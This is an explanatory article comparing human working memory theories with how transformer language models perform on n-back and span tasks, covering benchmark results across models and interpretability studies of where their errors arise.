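# Working memory tests applied to transformers: what they measure and whether the concept transfers

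## Working memory in people and context in transformers

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information for a short time and use or change it. People rely on it to multiply 17 by 6 without paper, or to follow a long sentence to its verb. Psychologists measure it with short artificial tasks, such as repeating a list of digits, and most adults start to fail after a handful of items. Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models also fail, often on the same items that people get wrong.

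Human-like failures on working memory tests are odd in a language model, because the list is part of its input and it can access every item at every step. The models may have a limit that resembles the human one but has a different cause, or the tests may measure something different in them, such as how well they follow instructions. Telling these explanations apart takes knowledge of both psychology and how the models work.

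### Storage and manipulation

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives mental calculation as its classic example of working memory. To multiply 17 by 6, a person might work out that 7 × 6 is 42, remember the 42 while working out that 10 × 6 is 60, and then add the two. Working memory includes both remembering the 42 and doing the calculation, whereas short-term memory, in the narrow sense, is only the remembering.

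*Working Memory* (Baddeley and Hitch, 1974) reported the experiments that linked short-term memory to thinking. Psychologists at the time widely assumed that the short-term store used in digit recall also served as a general workspace for thought, but they had little evidence for it. One patient was a serious problem for this assumption, because he could repeat back only two digits, yet his learning and comprehension showed no general impairment.

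Baddeley and Hitch tried to simulate the patient's condition in healthy students by filling up their short-term memory. The students judged, as fast as they could, whether a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters, while holding other letters or digits in mind. One or two extra letters made no reliable difference. Repeating six random digits aloud during the problem raised the average solution time from 2.79 to 4.27 seconds. Repeating the word "the" raised it only to 3.13 seconds, so talking alone did not explain most of the slowdown. The digits also slowed students more on the harder sentences (passives and negatives) than on the easy ones.

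In another of their experiments, students heard six letters before each reasoning problem. Students told to do well on both tasks maintained their reasoning speed but recalled only 3.7 of the six letters, compared with 5.5 when they could recall them immediately. Students told to prioritize recall remembered most of the letters, but their reasoning time rose from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds. Baddeley and Hitch inferred that people have a limited "work space" that they can divide between storage and processing.

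The damage was mild, though. The students went on reasoning while holding six digits, which nearly fill most people's span. The digit store could therefore be only part of the workspace, so Baddeley and Hitch added a second part, the "central executive", to direct attention and control the rest. Later versions of the model include a store for visual and spatial material and another for combined information. The executive remains the model's weak point. Critics call it a little man in the head who does whatever the theory leaves unexplained. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) concede that early follow-up studies gave little support to the idea that the executive itself trades storage against processing.

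### Seven items or four

The most famous estimate of the limit comes from the psychologist George Miller, in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of familiar units, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. He had first supposed that it holds a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. People recall about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. If 23 bits were the limit, people would recall 23 binary digits but only two or three random English words, which carry about 10 bits each. They actually recall about nine binary digits and five words.

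People can remember more by grouping items into bigger chunks. Eighteen binary digits are far too many to repeat back, but someone who has learned to rename each group of three as a single digit from 0 to 7 has only six things to remember. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, gives the example of FBICIAUSA, a string of nine letters that an American can remember as three chunks, FBI, CIA and USA.

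Seven is too high when people can neither rehearse the items nor group them. Cowan's earlier review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), gathered results from tasks that prevented both and put the limit at three to five chunks, about four on average. Miller did not object, and in an email that Cowan reproduces, he recalled suspecting as early as 1954 that the standard seven came from combining a rehearsed first part of the list with a last part still held in auditory memory.

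An adult can repeat about seven items with the help of rehearsal and grouping, and an estimated four without it. Anyone who compares a language model with "the human limit" has to say which number they mean and what counts as one item for the model.

### What causes the limit

Psychologists agree more on the existence of the working memory limit than on its cause. Baddeley and Hitch's model originally attributed it to decay, in which a memory trace fades within a couple of seconds unless the person silently rehearses it. The main evidence was that people recall fewer words when the words take longer to say. Later experiments cast doubt on that effect and on decay in general, and Hitch and colleagues now expect the question to stay open until there are better methods. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) weighed decay against two other explanations,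 limited resources and interference. Klaus Oberauer's department at the University of Zurich concludes in *The Capacity Limit of Working Memory* that decay is probably not a cause, a limited mental resource may be one, and interference probably explains a large part of the limit.

Four explanations other than decay matter for language models.

In slot theory, working memory has a small fixed number of slots, around four. A person remembers an item precisely if it has a slot and otherwise has to guess. In resource theory, there is no fixed number of items. All items share one limited resource, so each extra item makes the memory of every other item a little less precise. Sudden guessing would support slot theory and a gradual loss of precision would support resource theory, but the two are hard to distinguish because, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025)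 points out, a sufficiently imprecise memory looks just like a guess. The debate has run for about two decades, and Hitch and colleagues do not take a side.

Interference theories explain the limit on working memory by items disrupting one another, rather than by a fixed number of slots or a shared resource. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one randomly chosen word. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly chose other words from the same list and very rarely chose words that had not been on it. So they still remembered the words but had lost the link (the "binding") between each word and its place. A computer model by Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling working memory*, shows how this could happen. The model links each item to a marker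 for its position, neighbouring markers overlap, and the network stores all the links on top of one another. Recall with one marker therefore also retrieves parts of other items, and more of them when the list is longer.

Finally, the limit may lie mainly in executive attention, the ability to keep a goal active and block distractions. Randall Engle is the best-known defender of this view, which focuses much less on storage. Someone with a low score may have had enough storage for the items but lost focus on the task.

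### The n-back task

In an n-back task, a person sees a stream of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter n positions earlier. In 1-back, that means comparing each letter with the one just before it, which is easy. In 2-back, the person has to remember the last two letters in order, compare the new letter with the older of the two, then drop the older one and add the new one before the next letter appears. Performance drops steeply as n grows.

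Here is a 2-back run on the letters K, T, K, R, S, K:

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no match |
| 2 | T | none | no match |
| 3 | K | K | match |
| 4 | R | T | no match |
| 5 | S | K | no match |
| 6 | K | R | no match (lure) |

The K in position 3 is a match. The K in position 6 is a lure, an item that repeats a recent item at the wrong distance. There was a K three positions back, but a match requires one two positions back, where there was an R. Someone who answers "match" at position 6 has remembered the letter but confused its place, the same kind of mistake Oberauer found with word lists. People give false alarms on lures far more often than on letters they have not seen recently, but this difference is lost when all errors are scored alike.

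Another defect of plain accuracy is that a subject can get most answers right without remembering any letters. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) describes a much-used set of n-back sequences with 24 letters each, of which 8 are matches. A subject who always answers "no match" gets 16 of 24 right, or 67%.

Researchers therefore often report d′ (say "d prime"), a measure of how well someone tells matches from non-matches:

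d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the subject calls matches. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that the subject calls matches. z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. For a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.68.

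Now take a cautious subject who says "match" only when very sure, and who gets half of the matches with false alarms on just 4.6% of the non-matches. z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.046) is about −1.68, so d′ is again 1.68. The two subjects differ in their willingness to say "match" and are equally good at telling the two cases apart. A subject who says "match" 5% of the time, whatever the letter, gets a d′ of 0, although with 8 matches in 24 letters the accuracy would still be 65%. (The formula assumes that the evidence for matches and for non-matches follows two bell curves of equal width, and it breaks down at rates of exactly 0 or 1, which researchers have to adjust slightly.)

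Even d′ can fail to show that lures are causing a subject's errors. Suppose that 4 of the 16 non-matches in a sequence are lures, and a subject's only false alarms are on three of them. The false-alarm rate is 3 in 16, about 0.19. Three careless errors on the other non-matches would give the same rate and the same d′, so careful studies count false alarms on lures separately.

### Span tasks

A simple span task measures the longest list, such as a series of digits, that a person can repeat. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park et al., 2026) puts the typical adult's span at about seven digits in the order given and about five in reverse. A complex span task adds a second task between the items, such as checking whether (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 before the next number to remember appears. Researchers often prefer complex span for estimating working memory, and it is closer to what Baddeley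 and Hitch meant by the term because people must remember the items while processing other information. Psychologists care about these scores largely because they correlate with scores on reasoning and problem-solving tests, though researchers disagree about how far n-back and the span tasks measure the same ability.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer repeatedly takes a text and produces a probability for every possible next piece.

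The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words, or single characters. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Information about the token's place in the text enters here or in the next step, depending on the design. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. The model passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds to it. At the start, the vector at the last K in the 2-back example contains little more than "this is a K". Some layers later, it may also contain "there was a K three positions ago".

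Such facts about other positions arrive through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head works in three steps, which Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, describes in n-back terms. The current position first gives every position up to and including itself a score for how relevant it looks. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Last, it takes the weighted average of what those positions contain and adds the result to the current position's vector. The usual rule for the weights is the softmax:

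weight on position j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all positions

If the letter two back has a score of 3, its neighbours on either side have scores of 2, and everything else gets negligible weight, the three weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The head gives the correct letter the largest weight, but 42% of what it retrieves comes from the neighbours. Tripling the scores would raise the correct letter's share to 91%. Training therefore determines how sharply a transformer's attention focuses on an earlier letter.

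The word "attention" can mislead in comparisons of people and transformers. In *Working Memory and Attention* (2019), Oberauer distinguishes two meanings that psychologists give it, a limited resource and the selection of some information over the rest. A transformer's attention is a weighted average. It resembles selection in some ways, but it involves no effort and is not necessarily what Engle means by executive attention.

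After attention, each layer also processes each position's vector separately. The model then converts the top layer's output at the last position into probabilities for the next token. This single run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed when the model is built (the smallest GPT-2 has 12), and the model uses all of them for every token, whether it is easy or hard to predict.

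Information moves only upward within a pass. If layer 10 computes a result at one position, only layers 11 and above can read it from later positions. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore run out of layers, which limits what the model can work out before it writes anything. Hu and Lewis give the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono within one pass. They cite work by Biran and colleagues in which early layers solved the first step and later layers often failed to complete the second.

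Writing gets around this. After the model chooses a token, the program around it appends the token to the text and runs the model again. If the model writes "The performer was John Lennon", the name becomes input that is available from the first layer. Text that a model writes before its answer and can read back is called a chain of thought. The model uses it much as a person uses scratch paper to multiply large numbers.

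A transformer's context is everything it can attend to when it produces the next token: the instructions, the user's text, and what it has written so far.

### Why a human-like limit is surprising

In n-back, each letter disappears when the next one appears, so a person has to remember it. For a transformer, every letter stays in the context, and the vectors the model computed at each letter do not change as more letters follow. Some designs restrict certain layers to recent text, and every model has a maximum context length, but a 24-letter n-back sequence is far too short for either limit to matter. N-back would not test a person's memory if they had a printed copy of the letters and could count back with a finger, and a transformer always has the equivalent of that copy.

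Because the model loses no earlier items, decay cannot explain its limit. Gong concludes that the trouble must lie in how the model looks up an earlier letter and turns it into an answer.

The slot theory looks unpromising for transformers, because no part of the design has four or seven places for items. The resource theory fits better than one might expect. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so weight given to one position is unavailable to the others, and attention weight is at least formally a limited supply shared among positions. But a head can put nearly all of its weight on one position if that position's score is far enough above the rest, so the sum alone does not impose a limit of any particular size.

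Interference seems the most natural parallel between working memory and a transformer's context. Every attention head adds its output to the single residual stream vector at a position, including information from the wrong letters. Oberauer's network also stores several items on top of one another, which causes it to confuse neighbouring items. Hu and Lewis see another similarity in retrieval. Attention finds earlier items by matching a query from the current position against a key from each position, and some theories of human sentence comprehension describe memory retrieval in much the same way. However, people in Oberauer's model use the free moments between distractions to remove irrelevant material from memory, whereas a transformer cannot remove an earlier token from its context and can only give it little weight.

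A model may also score badly on 2-back because it did not understand that it should look two items back. Human subjects get practice runs and can say they are confused, and Hu and Lewis point out that language models are more reluctant to admit uncertainty. If a model was doing some other task, its low score is not evidence about its capacity.

### Four tests of transfer

Psychologists have not settled what working memory is in people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some doubt it is a distinct system and think it emerges from the rest of the mind and brain. Partly for this reason, whether the concept applies to transformers is not a single yes-or-no question, and it helps to look for four kinds of evidence separately.

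One question is whether models make the same errors as people. Do they get worse as n or the length of the list grows, and do they make mistakes on lures and other items from the same list, as people do? A low score is not enough to show this, because a model that plays 1-back when told to play 2-back will also do badly, with a pattern of errors that in a person would suggest a misunderstanding.

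Two systems can make the same mistakes through different mechanisms, which is why Gong looks inside the models. The realistic question is whether a description such as "similar items interfere when one of them is retrieved" is true of both people and models, since nobody expects neurons and attention heads to match in detail. Models are easier to test because researchers can alter a particular internal signal and see whether the errors go away. But how human memory works is still disputed, so a model could match interference theory without matching human memory.

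People who do well on complex span tests of working memory also tend to do well on reasoning problems and tests of attention control. If models with high spans are no better at these things than models with low spans, the span task is measuring something narrower in models than in people, even if their errors look similar. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

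People who oversee AI systems would like a capacity score to predict behavior outside the test, such as whether a model will lose track of a value halfway through a long job, or how much reasoning it can do without writing it down where someone can read it. Such a score would be useful even if the mechanism behind it had nothing in common with the human one. A model could also share the human mechanism exactly and still have a score that predicts nothing of practical interest, for instance because it writes down its intermediate results in real work.

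## N-back tests of language models

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) were, as far as Hu and Lewis know, the first to give the n-back task to a language model, in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*. They tested GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and concluded that its working memory has a limit of about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis gave the same letter sequences to a wider range of models and found that many of them did a different task from the one in the instructions. This explains many of the low scores, but probably not all.

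### The claim of a limit near three

Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one letter at a time, and it had to reply "m" for a match or "-" for anything else. They used 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n from 1 to 3, with 8 matches in each sequence. They also made a spatial version, in which each item was a 3×3 grid of text characters with an X in one cell. A match meant that the X was in the same cell as n grids earlier.

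GPT-3.5's d′ fell steeply as n grew. Gong and colleagues defined capacity as the n at which d′ drops to about 1, roughly the score of someone who catches 69% of the matches and wrongly reports a match on 31% of the non-matches. With letters, GPT-3.5 reached that point at 3-back. Human performance also tends to fall sharply at 3-back, so they called the two limits similar.

Adding three to six symbols such as # and % to each letter, and telling the model to ignore them, lowered d′ to about 1 even at 1-back. d′ still fell as n increased when the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and when it was asked to think step by step. In the basic spatial version, d′ was reliably above 1 only at 1-back.

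The capacity estimate of three is uncertain. Gong and colleagues chose the d′ threshold of 1 to suit the difficulty of the task, and a different threshold would have given a different capacity. Even with that threshold, the estimate varies between versions of the task. With feedback, d′ was not reliably above 1 at 2-back, which suggests a capacity of two. The step-by-step version was also a weak test of reasoning. Gong and colleagues instructed the model to answer before giving its reasons, so the reasons could help with later letters but not with the letter they explained.

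Gong and colleagues' results for other models are even harder to interpret as memory limits. Six open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) did not score reliably above 1 even at 1-back. By the rule, those models cannot remember even the letter they have just seen, although it is in the context. It seems more likely that they could not follow the instructions. GPT-4 scored above 1 on all 30 of its sequences at 3-back, but Gong and colleagues did not test larger values of n because the model was too expensive to run. They suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture, but GPT-4 is also a transformer, and they did not find its limit.

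### Models that do the wrong task

Answers of only "m" and "-" make it hard to notice when a model is doing 1-back instead of 2-back. Hu and Lewis therefore had models name the letters they were comparing, in answers such as "k and a are different".

Here is how the answers of someone doing 1-back would score on a 2-back test:

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct verdict | Answer of a 1-back player | Score |
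|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | none | different | F and none are different | correct |
| 2 | K | none | different | K and F are different | correct |
| 3 | F | F | identical | F and K are different | miss |
| 4 | T | K | different | T and F are different | correct |
| 5 | T | F | different | T and T are identical | false alarm |
| 6 | R | T | different | R and T are different | correct |
| 7 | T | T | identical | T and R are different | miss |
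| 8 | R | R | identical | R and T are different | miss |
| 9 | D | T | different | D and R are different | correct |

The player gets five of nine verdicts right without doing the task, but names only two letters correctly: the "none" at the start and the T at position 6, where the letters one back and two back are the same. Hu and Lewis use the share of correctly named letters, which they call retrieval accuracy, as their main measure.

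They used the same 50 sequences as Gong and colleagues and put a solved 24-letter example before each one. In the model names below, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Retrieval at 1-back | Retrieval at 2-back | Retrieval at 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
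| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

All eight models score perfectly at 1-back, so all of them can use the answer format and find an earlier letter. Four of them do very badly at 2-back. It would be very strange for a memory to hold one letter perfectly but almost never two, so Hu and Lewis looked for another explanation by closely studying one weak, one middling and one strong model.

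For each sequence, researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct 1-back, 2-back and 3-back answers. When instructed to do 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after a solved example. When it generated its own answers, it named the letter one back nearly every time, throughout the sequence. Gemma 2 27B also favored the 1-back answers when given only the instructions, but it favored the 2-back answers when the example was added. Llama 3.1 70B favored the 2-back answers with the instructions alone.

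Gemma started out doing 2-back, but from about halfway through the sequence its answers fitted 1-back better. Hu and Lewis suspected that it was copying its own mistakes, since its earlier answers are part of its input. To check, they replaced its first answers with ones that were correct for 1-back and varied how many they replaced. The more 1-back answers Gemma had in its history, the more it continued with 1-back, despite the instructions and the example. A history of correct 2-back answers was much less effective at keeping it on 2-back.

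Drift of this kind can look like a capacity limit in the average score. Suppose a model does 3-back perfectly until it has caught three of the eight matches, then switches to 1-back. It misses the other five matches and gives one false alarm, on a letter that appears twice in a row. Its hit rate is 3 in 8 and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 16, so its d′ is about 1.2. That is close to the threshold at which Gong and colleagues would put its capacity at three, even though the model had no difficulty holding three letters.

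Hu and Lewis think GPT-3.5 drifted in this way too. Its scores are similar to Gemma's, but the experiment with replaced answers was done on Gemma, so this is still a plausible guess for GPT-3.5.

### How examples and formats change the score

Hu and Lewis also gave models short practice rounds with corrections, like those that human subjects get. Each sequence had four letters, and a model had up to ten attempts to get two sequences in a row completely right. Qwen 1.5 14B never did. Given t, z, t, h, it compared each letter with the one before, and it made the same kind of mistake again after being corrected. But it did not always compare adjacent letters. In v, n, c, n, it got the c wrong, then correctly compared the last n with the n two back. It may have been copying the pattern of the first solved example it saw, which also ended with a match two back.

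For Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the long solved example with this short practice left 2-back retrieval at 99% but cut 3-back retrieval from 93% to 62%. Gemma 2 27B improved by 4 points at 2-back and got 5 points worse at 3-back. Shorter practice sequences seem unlikely to reduce a model's capacity, so a single n-back score means little without the prompt that produced it.

The answer format matters at least as much. In another version, the models had to write out the current letter, the letter one back and the letter two back before comparing them. Retrieval improved greatly, even for the weak models. One likely reason is that the format turns 2-back into copying. If the previous answer lists K as the current letter and F as one back, then K is now one back and F is two back, so the model only has to move each letter along by one place. Hu and Lewis do not count these scores as ordinary n-back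 results, because people have no time to recite the recent letters before each response.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory identifies reasoning limits in language models*, departed further from the usual procedure by showing all the items at once. Hu and Lewis object that this makes different demands on working memory. They are clearly right about people, who no longer have to remember the letters. The difference is smaller for a transformer, because earlier letters stay in its context either way. When letters arrive one at a time, the current letter is always the latest one, and the model has to look back a fixed distance from it. But when the full list is shown, the model also has to keep its place and ignore later letters. Scores from the two formats are therefore not interchangeable, and the full-list version is better described as a test of finding positions in a list.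 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that some of their smaller models' poor results might come from not understanding the task, but Hu and Lewis point out that they did not check this.

Spatial n-back allows a cleaner comparison of formats because the same grid, with an X in it, can be shown as text or as a picture. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, gave both versions to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. It did much worse with pictures. In a separate check, the model located the X in 77% to 82% of the pictures but only 54% to 70% of the text grids, so trouble locating the X does not explain the worse performance with pictures.

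GPT-3.5 did better on larger grids, even though they have more places to confuse. At 2-back, its d′ was reliably above 1 with a 7×7 grid but not with a 3×3 grid. Gong and colleagues guessed that there was less interference between items on larger grids. According to Liang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found the same advantage in people and models, and suggested that larger grids are easier for people to search by eye and give models a longer text input. Input length does not explain the advantage, because the model also did better on larger grids when they were shown as pictures, which each took up 86 tokens regardless of grid size.

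Liang and colleagues favor interference as the explanation. In a small grid the X often returns by chance to a cell it occupied a moment ago, which produces more lures (non-matches that repeat a recent position). At 1-back, where the model did well enough for them to analyze its errors, it had more trouble telling matches from lures than from other non-matches on all but the smallest grids. This is better evidence of a human-like pattern than both limits being near three, because it concerns which items cause errors.

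### What remains after controls for confusion

Llama 3.1 70B is a good test of whether misunderstanding the task explains all n-back failures, because it clearly understood the task. Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back and again measured the probability of the answers for each possible distance. For every n up to 9, the answers for the correct distance were the most probable, and the probability fell off evenly on both sides of that distance. A model doing 1-back instead would not produce this pattern.

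Its accuracy still declined. At 8-, 9- and 10-back, it named the right letter 75%, 66% and 57% of the time, and its verdicts were right 83%, 78% and 72% of the time. The last figure is only slightly better than the 67% it would get by always answering "different". Hu and Lewis then gave it solved examples of increasing difficulty, from 1-back up to the level of the test. This raised its 10-back accuracy to 72% for naming the letter and 85% for verdicts.

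Better examples recovered part of the loss, and even better ones might recover more. But the model was doing the right task and still got worse as n grew, which could be explained by a capacity limit or by positions farther back being harder to pick out. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at three or four letters. People can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind, so a model that names the correct letter ten places back more than half the time does not have the same numerical limit.

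A more direct control is to stop the model from building on its own mistakes. Gong, who was first author on the GPT-3.5 study, did this in 2026 with 15 models by filling in the correct answers to all earlier letters. Performance still fell as n increased, although the instructed rule best fitted the answers in 76 of 90 combinations of model and n. This is probably the best reply to Hu and Lewis, who claimed only that confusion explains part of the decline.

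Confusion remains a problem, however. Liang and colleagues checked whether the model's preference for "match" over "non-match" on each grid followed repeats one, two or three places back. It followed repeats one place back most closely, even when the instructions were for 2-back or 3-back. Gong tested models from the same Qwen2.5 family and found that they mostly followed the correct rule. The studies differ in several ways, including Gong's use of letters rather than grids, but the most obvious explanation is that Gong gave the models three solved sequences first, while Liang and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts without such examples. Small models may well be able to do the task but fail to infer it from a short instruction.

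### Newer models at the top of the scale

By 2026 the n-back test had become easy for many models, at least at the levels normally given to people. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave 1-, 2- and 3-back to nine models and recruited 50 people for comparison. They wanted to know whether models can imitate human forgetting, so besides an ordinary prompt they tried one that asked the model to behave like a person with limited memory. They also tried a version in which the model could save at most four short notes and had to answer from those alone. Here is the accuracy of six of the models over the three levels together:

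| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to imitate a person | Four notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 100% | 99.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 100% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.5% | 69.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |

People averaged 86.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the two "thinking" models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, all scored above that average with the ordinary prompt.

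A model that forgot every letter and guessed would still get some answers right, so a score of exactly 0% has to come from something else, such as answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. The last column supports this. The same model scored 84.8% when it could keep only four notes, and a score limited by memory should not rise when memory becomes scarcer. Llama 3.3 70B more than doubled its score when the prompt asked it to imitate a forgetful human, which a misunderstood instruction could explain but a shortage of memory would not.

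A thinking model can list the recent letters in its chain of thought and count back through them, much as the models did when Hu and Lewis had them recite. A perfect score achieved this way is little evidence of what the model can do without written steps. But written reasoning cannot fully explain these results, because Qwen3 8B also scored 99.6% with thinking turned off.

Wang and colleagues did not test beyond 3-back, where Llama 3.1 70B had already retrieved 93% of the letters in the earlier study. Their results rule out a general limit of three for transformers, but do not show whether the newer models would also get worse at 8-back or 10-back. The results also do not show how often lures would cause errors, because the scores do not separate lures from other letters.

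## Where n-back errors arise inside the model

The 15 language models Gong tested got worse at n-back as n grew, even though they mostly followed the right rule, so confusion about the task does not explain all their errors. Since every letter was in their context, something must go wrong in how they use that context.

There are two main proposed explanations for n-back errors in transformers. Suppose the letters r, t, k, r arrive in a 2-back test. The correct answer for the last r is "no match", because the letter two back is t. The first r, three back, is a lure. According to the precision account, a model that answers "match" should have put most of its attention on the t, but put too much on neighbouring positions and picked up the r there. According to the interference account, attention reached the t, but traces of other recent letters had mixed into the same running vector, and the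 leftover r caused the wrong answer.

Both accounts predict false alarms on lures, so error rates cannot distinguish them. If imprecise attention causes the errors, attention should be off target when the model errs, and sharpening it should help. If interference from the other letters causes them, attention should still be on target for many errors, and removing those letters should help more than sharpening attention.

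### Probes, patching and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact from a model's internal vectors. Researchers run the model on many examples, save the vectors from one layer, and train the probe to predict, for example, whether a repeated letter was two or three places back. The probe only compares a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a threshold. If it is accurate on new examples, the layer contains the information in a form that later layers could easily use.

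Later layers may not use this information, however. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that models can encode properties of a sentence even when their task does not need them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method in which researchers overwrite some of the model's internal values with values saved from a run on a different input. For 2-back, one run could end in t, k, t, where the answer is "match", and the other in r, k, t, where it is "no match". If copying a single attention head's output from the first run into the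 second moves the answer toward "match", that head carries information the decision depends on.

According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), copying from the intact run into the altered one gives evidence that a component is sufficient for a behavior, while copying the other way gives evidence that it is necessary. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that which components appear important can depend on how researchers alter the input and score the output.

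Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs. If performance collapses, the model depended on the input-specific information in that output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied the same idea to a single property, deleting it from the model's vectors and measuring how much worse the model does at its main task. This tests directly whether the model was using that property.

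### Small transformers trained on n-back

Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed the precision account in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They took the idea from Engle's executive attention theory of human working memory. They trained very small transformers only on n-back so that the mechanism would be easy to see. The main version had one layer with one attention head, and they trained 50 copies for each n on 800 sequences of 24 letters.

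At the start of training, the head spread its attention almost evenly over all the letters so far. During training, its attention shifted to the letter n places back, and accuracy at each position rose with the attention that position gave to the correct letter. The models' test accuracy fell steadily from 1-back to 6-back.

Gong and Zhang measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is the sum of −w × log(w) over all the attention weights w. If a position puts all its weight on one letter, its entropy is 0. Splitting the weight evenly between two letters gives 0.69, and spreading it evenly over 24 gives about 3.18. Total entropy rose and accuracy fell as n increased. They concluded that dispersed attention might cause the capacity limit.

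This is only a correlation, and a larger n could disperse attention and lower accuracy for separate reasons. The limit was also much weaker in slightly bigger models. Most of those with two layers or several heads got over 95% right at every n tested. Gong and Zhang took the slight remaining decline as a sign that transformers have an inherent capacity limit, but they warned against directly comparing such simple models with pretrained ones.

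### Why two layers are enough

A single attention layer has trouble with n-back because it computes a weighted average, which is a poor way to tell whether two letters are the same, so the difficulty has little to do with memory.

A one-layer model cannot separate matches from non-matches if it gives fixed weights to the current letter and the letter n back, then makes a linear decision with no other processing. Its score for "match" is the sum of one number that depends on the current letter and another that depends on the earlier letter. With two letters, A and B, the pairs AA and BB must score above some threshold, and AB and BA must score below it. But the scores of AA and BB have the same sum as those of AB and BA, because each sum counts A and B once in each position. Two scores above the threshold cannot have the same sum as two scores below it.

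Gong confirmed this in 720 trained one-layer models. Forcing their attention into a fixed mix of the current letter and the letter n back brought d′ to within 0.07 of zero, even though those are the two letters the task compares. A one-layer model can only succeed by making its attention depend on the letters, for example by giving the earlier letter more weight when it equals the current one. The decision then depends on how much the attention weights shift, and every other letter in the sequence also affects those weights.

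With two layers, the model can split the job:

1. A head in the first layer attends n places back, going by position alone, and copies the letter it finds there into the current position's residual stream. The current letter is already in that vector.
2. The second layer compares the two letters, which are now in the same place. The rest of the sequence no longer competes with them.

Going from 2-back to 5-back changes only the distance in the first step, so there is no obvious reason for performance to fall. Gong trained two-layer models with a residual stream, and d′ stayed between 4.5 and 7.8 from 1-back to 6-back, depending on the model's way of encoding position. One model learned all six levels, with a cue to tell it which n to use. (The processing that follows attention in an ordinary transformer layer could also do the comparison, so strictly even a second attention layer is optional.)

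The design depends on how the model encodes position. The ALiBi scheme lowers attention scores steadily with distance, so among equally relevant letters a head always scores the most recent one highest and cannot single out the letter three back. Models with ALiBi, or with no position code, scored only 1.3 to 1.8 at every n. The theory does not explain why they also failed at 1-back, where the most recent earlier letter is the correct one.

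The precision account was only partly right, even for one-layer models. If blurred positions caused the decline, the gap between the attention scores for the correct distance and its neighbours should shrink as n grows, and models with a bigger gap should make fewer false alarms on lures. Gong measured the gap in 300 one-layer models and found neither pattern. Sharpening their trained attention lowered d′ by about 0.5 at 1-back, because these models use the weight on other positions to compute the answer. Competition for attention still seems to play some role, since the decline flattened when Gong removed the rule that weights must sum to one, or let the head use only its highest scores.

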